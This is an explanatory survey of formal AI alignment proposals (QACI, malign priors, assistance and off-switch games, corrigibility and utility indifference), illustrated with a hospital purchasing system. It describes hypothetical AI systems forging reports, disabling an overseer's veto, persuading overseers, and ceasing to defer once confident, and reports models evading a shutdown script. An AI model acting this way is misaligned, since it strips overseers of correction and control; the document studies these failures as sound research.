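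In QACI, a person receives a question as a computer file, thinks for a fixed interval and saves an answer as another file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. An answer can contain the next question, so many short intervals can add up to a long deliberation. Leake and Persson present the mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and believe it fills in most of the critical details.

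The formula still has to find the two files in a mathematical description of the universe, which Orthogonal calls the blob location problem. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* handles this with a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. Each split comes with one rule for extracting the corresponding data from other possible worlds and another for replacing it with different data. In most other worlds the extraction returns garbage, and the stated hope is that the correct cases will outweigh the noise.

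If the splits that return the person's real answer have only 1% of the weight, they still decide the outcome as long as the other 99% favours no plan over any other. But if 2% of the weight consistently favours the same wrong plan, that plan wins.

### Leaving humans out of the formula

A formula could also define whom an AI system should serve without modelling people or their values. One idea is that a society working on alignment should have computing power within a narrow band, because with too little it couldn't pose the problem, and with far more it would already have built self-improving AI. The formula would count as an individual any system above a threshold of computing power whose parts are well integrated and work towards common ends, and would always choose the largest such unit. The threshold excludes a single cell, and choosing the largest unit avoids counting the two halves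 of a brain as two people. A company doesn't qualify because its members keep pursuing ends of their own.

Computing power doesn't single out people. By a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the supercomputer Frontier performs about 10¹⁸, so any threshold low enough to include a person also includes Frontier, unless the test of integration excludes it. Too high a threshold could leave out young children. Even a perfect rule would determine only whose interests count, and something else would have to determine what those individuals want. That could be simpler than a theory of human values, such as a policy of leaving them alone, but that policy wouldn't help the hospital with its purchasing.

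### Finding the right person

The other proposals depend on pointing at real people. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in a brain model is a hidden ethical decision. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people care about others. If the deliberation lasts for centuries, small choices like this could completely change its result.

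Christiano's best reply is that H only starts the process. Once the person has access to T, they can simulate other minds, including the unfamiliar ones people may one day become, and correct for their own limitations. QACI avoids the choice between a model with hunger and one without because it refers to the actual person, but this creates the problem of locating the files.

One participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that people's values may be partly selfish. If so, even faithfully simulated people might direct the AI system to benefit themselves instead of the living. Choosing an unusually altruistic person to simulate would reduce this risk, but that is the kind of ethical choice the formula was supposed to postpone.

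### Keeping the deliberation sane

Another participant imagined being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer one moral question. They said that after ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community to work with.

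This removes the loneliness but creates other problems. Critics thought it far too hard for one person to build the community, keep it productive and stop everyone's values from drifting. Someone with complete control over their surroundings might also choose pleasure and never return to the question. Christiano noted that the person would soon realise the situation is hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Yudkowsky's version partly addresses these problems by including human interaction from the beginning, because he thinks the extrapolation shouldn't produce the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell".

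The person could also accidentally start a program that never ends, in which case no answer would ever arrive. Christiano suggested a safeguard that would let the person run anything that takes less than, say, a million years without risk of a crash. He didn't want to limit every computation, because the person may eventually need arbitrarily long ones, so some risk of an endless loop remains.

Nobody has ever observed a person in conditions remotely like these, so there is little evidence that the deliberation would go well, though none of these objections proves that it would fail.

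### A prior that someone else can manipulate

The search for H needs a rule for choosing between models that explain the brain data equally well. The standard mathematical choice is the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, which Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior gives every program that outputs a string of data a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program 10 bits shorter than another therefore gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times its weight.

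In 2016 Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", meaning that it gives substantial weight to hypotheses in which someone is trying to manipulate the prediction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws of physics, and intelligent life evolves in some of them.
2. The inhabitants of such a universe may want to influence other universes, including ones where people base important decisions on the universal prior.
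3. They simulate those people and output exactly the data that the people have recorded so far. At the decisive moment they output something that serves their own ends.
4. The program for all this can be short. It has to specify only the laws of physics, the starting conditions and where to read the output, because the civilisation and its plan arise when the program runs.

For the pharmacist, the honest program describes our universe and then the location of her brain. The manipulative program also has to identify her, but it may need less information to do so. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that manipulators would care only about decision-makers, so their program needn't distinguish her from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. If their program is shorter than the honest one, the formula may select a false pharmacist who matches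 every recording and then reaches whatever conclusion the manipulators want.

Wyeth had rejected the argument before and now thinks it isn't obviously flawed, but he still guesses the prior isn't malign in practice. For the argument to work, the other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have enough computing power for a great many simulations. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing universes they will never visit. The manipulative hypothesis also loses weight whenever a decisive moment passes without interference.

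That last point doesn't help the 2012 formula much. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a similar case, in which people use the prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They can check the prediction when the year ends. But nobody will ever see what H concludes after centuries with T, so no later observation could expose a false H.

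*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that the manipulators would have to understand the prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A reply in the same discussion is that such gaps in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. Neither side has shown how large the gap would be in this case.

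A participant in the 2012 discussion suggested letting the hypothetical person choose a better prior for the AI system. This might improve the system's later reasoning, but it can't help the formula identify the person, because that step already requires a prior.

If the person in the formula simulates the AI system, the system could manipulate that person into giving an answer that is easy to maximise. The reply in the 2012 discussion is that the deliberation should take no outside input, and that the people in it shouldn't simulate the system until they know how to do so safely. These precautions are sensible, but they again rely on the people staying sane and careful.

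### Too little computing power

A real system would have to estimate U with limited resources. Christiano argued that it could make useful judgements long before it understood U completely. People can already tell that U would probably give torture a low score, and a system that can carry out any reasoning people can would reach the same conclusion.

A critic constructed a counterexample to this. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and recovering the data from the code is infeasible in practice. Suppose the formula contains only a hash of the brain data and an instruction to recover the data by brute force. U is unchanged, and people still expect it to score torture badly because they know whose brain it refers to. But a system that has only the formula can infer nothing about the person, so plans C and E might both get an expected score of 0.5.

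Christiano replied that the system could notice that people have good models of one another, and use those models or ask people questions. The critic doubted that a weak system could form a usable model of a person, or that people could answer its questions when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The hash is artificial, but the example shows that a formula can have a definite and acceptable meaning and still give a system no usable guidance.

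Ignorance of the goal may also make a system dangerous. A system that doesn't know what U favours still has a reason to acquire computers and energy to find out, and several participants worried that it might destroy what people value in the process. One of them answered that a system clever enough to see why it should take control could also see that it should do so without destruction. That works only if the system learns early enough that U favours avoiding destruction. Yudkowsky's rule that the system should stop when it is too uncertain deals with the danger more directly.

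Small errors are a problem even for a well-informed system. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the deliberation might settle on a function U′ that is close to the right one but could produce very different results when maximised. Christiano's formula doesn't reduce this risk, because the system still pursues the highest score it can find.

### A goal that nobody can inspect

Even if all these worries are unfounded and every policy that maximises U is safe, the hospital still couldn't check whether its system was maximising U. Its staff could read the formula and confirm that it contains the right recording, but they couldn't look up the score of any plan.

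The staff could test the system's estimates on easy cases, such as whether forging reports is bad. But the formula is meant to go beyond what people already know. If the system recommends a strange plan because the pharmacist would approve of it after 300 years of thought, it may have found something the staff have missed, or it may have made a mistake. The pharmacist can't settle the matter by objecting, since the formula gives authority to her idealised self. Testing many plans doesn't help either, because someone has to be able to recognise a bad result. Yudkowsky saw the political form of this problem, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought different precautions apply to a superintelligent system, but people would still need a reason to trust its extrapolation over Fred's protest.

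Christiano's later work relies more on people who are present and can respond. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an Arbital essay from this line of work, starts with a program that predicts observations very well and uses it to approximate a person's considered judgement. The plan is then to scale the method down, so that a mediocre predictor gives a mediocre version of the right answer. His 2018 definition of alignment also refers to a living operator, who, unlike H, can notice mistakes and correct them. But operators have to judge under time pressure, perhaps while other AI systems try to mislead them, and without the centuries of calm that H had in the formula.

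The problem of priors also arises outside the formula. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that training a neural network implicitly relies on a "wrong" prior, which makes the network generalise in ways that people don't endorse. He concludes that this is a problem for alignment as well as efficiency.

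## Measuring a system against a person: usefulness, imitation and assistance

Christiano's 2012 formula depends on a person who deliberates for centuries in a simulation. Criteria based on an ordinary person doing an ordinary job are easier to test. A system could satisfy one of these by being as useful as the person, acting as the person does, or helping the person get what they want.

### As useful as a well-motivated person

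*The steering problem* defines usefulness by comparison with an imaginary person called Hugh. H is a black box that behaves like Hugh, perhaps because it consults him remotely. A program P is at least as useful as Hugh for a task X if people can efficiently turn every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much longer, need many more resources or much more human labour, or have significant additional side effects.

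Suppose Hugh chooses purchasing plans for the hospital, and nobody checks his work because he wants the hospital to do well. A program that forged a shortage report once in a thousand decisions would fail the test, even if it were cheaper and faster than he is. The hospital would have to pay someone to check every plan, and the definition excludes that extra labour. A program that negotiated better contracts than Hugh would pass, because it doesn't have to act as he would.

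The program's author can use black boxes with Hugh's level of ability. For example, a question-answering box takes a statement and returns a probability, and it is Hugh-level if its judgements are never predictably worse than his. A box that runs any algorithm in a single step would be Hugh-level on every precisely stated task, but it still isn't clear how to build a useful assistant from it, so Christiano treats usefulness as a separate problem from ability. "Well-motivated" can mean that Hugh wants the user's project to succeed. A stricter version requires the program to match Hugh whoever he is.

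Christiano warned that safety research can narrow a problem too far when it starts with a vague question, such as how to make an AI do good things, and quickly moves to a narrow one, such as what kind of reasoning process trusts itself. He wanted a precise statement of the large problem, which would help researchers choose the right narrow questions and would be easier to discuss with people outside the field.

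The definition is still vague in places. Someone has to decide which side effects are significant, which requires a judgement of true value. Someone also has to choose the tasks that matter, because P counts as useful overall if it matches Hugh on "the tasks we care most about". The definition assumes the black boxes already exist. Christiano acknowledges that people might produce harmful goal-directed behaviour while building those abilities, a risk the steering problem doesn't cover. While working on the steering problem, he came to think it was easier than he had expected, but also a smaller share of the whole safety problem.

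### Copying a person

An obvious way to match Hugh is to copy him. To turn imitation into a formal criterion, we need a measure of how far the system's behaviour is from the person's. One common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

d = ½ Σ |π(x) − h(x)|,

where π(x) is the probability that the system chooses plan x and h(x) is the probability that the person does.

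Suppose the hospital requires d to be at most 0.01. A system chooses plan A (do nothing) 49% of the time instead of 50%, chooses plan E (forge reports and disable the veto) 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and otherwise matches the human buyer exactly. Then d = ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, so the system passes. But its average true value is 3.23 − 0.01 × 1000 = −6.77, which is much worse than doing nothing.

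An error of size d can lower average true value by at most d times the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Here the gap is 18 + 1000 = 1018, so d = 0.01 allows a loss of up to 10.18. The hospital would need d below about 0.001 to guarantee a loss of no more than 1. If the worst outcome were a thousand times worse, d would have to be roughly a thousand times smaller.

The usual measures of imitation barely detect this kind of error. A system that predicts a person's choices is typically scored by average log loss, which weights each choice by how often the person makes it. The buyer almost never picks plan E, so a mistake about it hardly changes the score. The system above scores about 1.155, compared with 1.147 for a perfect copy. Watching the system doesn't help much either, because there is a 33% chance that it will never choose plan E in 100 decisions.

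In Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano says his proposals assume that the learning algorithm's errors are very small, that they come mostly at the beginning, or that there is no small set of "make or break" decisions. Plan E is such a decision. He would prefer algorithms that can tolerate a modest number of failures at any time, even if an adversary chooses when. He also warns that failures may be correlated across AI systems. If every hospital bought the same purchasing system, they might all lose their vetoes in the same week.

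A perfect copy of the hospital's buyer would have the buyer's faults too. *The steering problem* makes the same point about an AI system that runs an academic conference. If it imitates successful organisers, it can't do better than they do, and it probably won't do as well unless someone explains which features of a conference matter and why. Imitation has one advantage over maximising savings, because a good copy doesn't search for the highest-scoring plan and so has no special tendency to find plan E.

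### Working towards a reward that only the person knows

A system can do better than the person it observes if it uses their behaviour as evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of

- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player;
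- a rule T that gives the probability of the next state after both have acted;
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only the human sees;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ), which both players know, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot's objective is always the human's reward, and only its estimate of θ changes. If it sees someone who wants coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

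Because the robot is learning, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and we can assume that the robot starts out thinking every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ = 0.51, a human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is probably well above a half and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, they get only 1 at first, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Teaching in this way is better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that merely copied the human would not infer anything about θ from the human's choice.

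Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, to act optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not the history of the game. But finding the best policy still means planning over all the beliefs it might come to hold, which is usually intractable, and for years researchers solved only games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a building game based on Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house whose design the assistant can't see in advance, and each correct block adds 1 point while each wrong one subtracts 1. Their method trains a neural network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then searches through possible continuations.

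In simulation, a model of a human builder working alone completed 70.8% of the house in about 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, it completed 79.8% in about 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method contributed almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and it learned to build little. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant. They found it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by a process like the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models, and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

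The assistant also learned from correction. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks as well. This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful system, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and could do nothing worse than misplace blocks.

### The off switch

Assistance games became prominent in safety research partly because they give a system a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is considering one action but doesn't know its value to the human, U. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

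Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If the human judges perfectly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot gains 4.8 by waiting, which is exactly the expected harm that the human prevents. With a perfect judge, the gain over the next best option is always

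Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

In the example this is min{6, 4.8} = 4.8. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot gains by waiting because the human's decision carries information about U. A random power cut carries no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

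Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the action is worth, then waiting is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 12e = 6 − 10.8e.

This is more than 1.2 only if e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 8% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.9. They don't think a system should always defer, though. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

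Waiting must also not reduce the payoff. In the example, if delay lowers the payoff by more than 4.8, acting immediately is better, even if the human never errs.

The human also needs to know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code that should delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

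| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, for the human's benefit. This complicates safety, because someone who sees only that the assistant didn't ask can't tell whether it had a good reason or the wrong objective.

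Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human if the human knows everything it knows. They also construct games in which telling the human more makes the assistant defer less. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect.

### Regret when some mistakes are permanent

In an off-switch game, the robot knows what each option does. A real system also has to learn how the world works, and researchers usually measure its success at this by regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the expected reward of the system's own policy. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the system has learned enough to do almost as well as the best policy on average.

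No system can achieve this if it might make a permanent mistake before it has learned to avoid it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a trap where every later reward is 0. In another world, the two actions are swapped. If a system doesn't know which world it is in, a wrong first choice loses it about 1,000 in reward over 1,000 rounds. Choosing by a coin toss loses about 500 on average, and any other rule does worse in one of the two worlds. Any system's regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

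Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either restart the world after each one or judge each episode only from the position in which it begins. If the world doesn't restart, a system that ruins everything in the first episode can still score well later, because later episodes are judged from the ruined position. Kosoy points out that algorithms of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. A hospital could not accept such an algorithm, because it might permanently lose its pharmacist's veto.

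Kosoy's solution is to let the system hand a decision to an adviser, watch what the adviser does and learn from it. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some small ε. The system begins with a finite list of N hypotheses about the world and the adviser, one of which is true, and drops any that become too improbable. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it hands the decision to the adviser.

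Kosoy proves that the average loss per round then shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of rounds that matter. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, the loss is 0.1 per round with 10 delegations over 10,000 rounds, and 0.01 with 100 delegations over 100 million rounds. The constants can be large, since the factor for the loss grows at least as fast as N^1.5. The result still goes beyond imitation, because the system learns to act almost optimally even if the adviser finds the best action only 1% of the time.

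However, the adviser has to be completely safe, and the hospital's buyer isn't, because the buyer chooses plan E once in a thousand decisions. If all the remaining hypotheses include this habit, the system treats plan E as safe. The reward must also track true value. If it measured savings, plan E would count as a success under the regret bound.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) combine regret with assistance in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round the human learns what they currently want and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before it responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. "Assistance regret" compares their total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. Even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. But the paper gives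 efficient algorithms for both players that guarantee nearly 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's total. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee is therefore about 0.57. That may be acceptable for an assistant whose mistakes do little harm. But each round of this game starts afresh, and a mistake can lose at most 1, so the result doesn't cover the traps that led Kosoy to introduce an adviser. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, whereas the hospital has no record of true value.

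### A wrong model of the person

The robot in an assistance game learns about θ through a model of how people behave, and it considers only the values of θ that its designer thought of. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot will refuse even its first order if none of those values makes that order the best one. If the hospital's system considered many possible goals, but none in which emergency stock mattered, it would conclude that the pharmacist had made a mistake when she ordered it to keep the stock. The paper also finds that a robot that acts on the single most likely θ behaves the same whatever level of human error it assumes.

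A robot can also be impossible to correct when the right goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side or on top would be equally good. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, so someone who wanted the other shape would place the block at the side half the time. If the robot initially gives the wanted shape a probability b, a block at the side raises this to

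b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the result is only 1/3, and the robot completes the wrong shape. A block on top would make it more confident in the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing the person can do will stop the robot, even if it believes the person is perfectly rational.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wanted shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a class of games in which people can signal each goal with a different action. Earlier critics worried that such a robot depends too much on people intending to teach it. The reply is that the robot responds more strongly to what people do, so they have more control over the outcome. That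 helps people who know how the robot will read them, but someone who wants the other shape and puts the block at the side without knowing this may now get the wrong one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also treat the accuracy of the human model as a central problem. The best models they found combined imitation of real players with planning, and the resulting assistant worked with real people as well as simulated ones. The objection is therefore less serious for building houses, where researchers can collect many examples of what people do. They would probably find it harder to collect enough examples of people reacting to a system that disables vetoes.

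*The Specification Trap* makes the more basic objection that the person may have no utility function for the robot to learn. Being unsure which function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Part of the off-switch argument holds even so, because a pharmacist who can't put money and patient safety on one scale can still reject forged reports. But when she can't rank the options, averages such as 1.2 and 6 mean nothing, and the theorem doesn't apply.

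### When the system has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Let p be its probability that the action in the off-switch example is worth +10. Waiting then beats acting only if the human's error rate e is below

12(1 − p) / (12(1 − p) + 10p).

| p | Value of acting immediately | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
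| 0.6 | 1.2 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 1.2% |

At p = 0.99, a human who is wrong 2% of the time is no longer worth consulting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a game in which the human first signals a preference and the robot uses the signal to estimate the human's utilities. When the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those utilities.

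Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* goes further, arguing that an uncertain system may have a better option than letting people shut it down, even if they know more about its real goal than it does. It could learn the goal by observing them and then pursue it without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about U. With other sources, a robot might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

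One reply is that deference should end once the system has learned what people want. At p = 0.99, a perfect judge would add only 0.12 to the value of acting immediately, so people lose very little. This holds if the 0.99 is accurate. If the action is in fact good only 60% of the time, the robot still acts because it believes the 0.99, and people lose 4.8 on average compared with a perfect judge. An off switch is supposed to protect people from this kind of mistaken confidence. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

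Designers could try to keep the system permanently uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this would make the system less useful, because it creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss is greater when the system has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve also doesn't give the system a reason to defer to people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that a system can average over such uncertainty and then behave as if it had a fixed objective. It has a reason to defer only while it expects people to tell it something new.

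Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The incentive is reliable only if the designer correctly specifies the range of possible rewards and their initial probabilities, and mistakes in doing so are a large part of what people wanted the off switch to protect against. Carey therefore recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

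## Letting people correct or switch off the system

In an assistance game, a system obeys because it is learning what someone wants, and it can stop obeying when the learning goes wrong. Another approach makes obedience itself the criterion. The definition involves a button, a person who may press it and the system's response, but not what the person values. This is the main reason that correctability, which the literature calls "corrigibility", appeals to people who want proofs. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone guarding an AI of uncertain motives with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI could seize the detonator or the person, so he asks what would change if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

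### What a correctable system has to do

The standard list of requirements comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. In their version:

1. The system shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
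5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

They expect most goals to violate the second requirement by default, because a system that is switched off can't pursue its goal. The third requirement matters because a system that gained from shutdown might deliberately do harm to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think this danger is not so serious. They propose building systems whose goal is to be shut down, so that a system that escapes human control switches itself off instead of harming anyone.

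The evidence that current systems resist shutdown is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen language models, all since superseded. The models were solving mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team tested three leading models and found that they stopped resisting once told how to shut themselves down. Thorstad concludes that such results are far from showing that systems would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. That seems right, though the results don't show that systems wouldn't resist, either.

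Soares and colleagues want a system that never has an incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button. They reject the option of subtracting a penalty whenever it does either, because the system would still gain by influencing people and so would have a reason to search for methods that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

Two hospital cases can test the proposals, with the pharmacist's veto as the button. In the first case, forging shortage reports saves 101 if it succeeds, but the pharmacist notices and stops the forgery 90% of the time, which leaves savings at 0. Plan E forges the reports and also disables the veto, which reduces savings by 1, to 100. A system that maximises expected savings chooses plan E, because expected savings are 100 for plan E, 20 for plan C and 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 for forging alone. In the second case, the system never touches the veto. It proposes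 plan D, which cuts the emergency stock, and writes a summary that persuades the pharmacist not to veto the plan.

### Making the system indifferent to the button

Soares and colleagues study a system that acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. U_N is its ordinary goal, and U_S is a goal that rewards shutting down. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. They prove that this fails when U_S gives too little or too much reward. If the ordinary goal is worth 20 and shutdown is worth 0, the system will give up some value to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 50, it will give up some value to have someone press it.

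Their construction, a variant of Armstrong's, adds a correction f to the shutdown reward:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here a₁ is the system's first action. The correction gives an action the same expected value, E[U_N | no press; a₁], whether or not anyone presses the button. The system therefore won't give up any expected utility to change the chance of a press. Once someone presses the button, no later action can affect f, so the system follows U_S and shuts down.

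In the first hospital case, the indifferent system scores forging alone at 101, plan E at 100 and plan C at 20, so it forges the reports but leaves the veto intact. The veto doesn't deter it because it plans as if nobody will ever use the veto. If the true value is −1000 for a successful forgery and 0 for a stopped one, the average is −100, which is much better than plan E but much worse than plan C.

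The construction also fails the fourth requirement. If the system writes new ordering software and leaving out the veto saves 0.01, it will leave out the veto, however low the result scores on U_S, because f compensates it for the loss. *Human Control* (2023) separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because a system that has already created disobedient subsystems may obey and still fail to stop everything.

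The other failure comes from conditioning on "no press". In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If the system builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, so the system values building the arm at 10. It acts as though the arm could make the coin land heads.

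The same flaw can lead the system to persuade people. In the second hospital case, indifference works at first. Plan D is worth 40 with or without the persuasive summary, so the system won't spend anything on persuading the pharmacist. But suppose a plan saves either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and she stops the system whenever savings reach 30 because they look suspicious. If the system leaves her alone, savings are always 10 when she doesn't stop it. If it persuades her that large savings are normal, they average 20, so it will give up almost 10 in savings to change her mind.

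Soares and colleagues thought that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning, about what would happen if nobody pressed the button, might fix the coin problem. The failure with successors seemed harder to fix. They also thought U_S was hard to specify. If someone presses the button while the system is putting up a building, dropping its machinery at once might endanger people, but dismantling the building safely could keep the system active for days. They concluded that no proposal met all five requirements.

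### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the system a positive reason to defer. The system maximises a weighted sum of five terms, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The first term is +1 if the system waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. The second penalises any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works. The third is +1 if everything the system tells people is true and −1 otherwise. The fourth is a penalty meant to keep the system's impact low. The fifth is ordinary usefulness, which must stay between −B and B.

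The weights have to be far enough apart that usefulness can never outweigh a safety term. Nayebi requires

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅,

where c_min is a constant between −1 and 0 that sets the scale of the low-impact penalty. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The table applies them to the hospital, with savings divided by 100. It counts forged reports as false messages and assumes that the low-impact term measures only whether the veto works.

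| Term | Weight | Propose plan C and wait | Carry out plan E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 10 | +1 | −1 |
| Working switch | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Low impact | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 16.2 | −27 |

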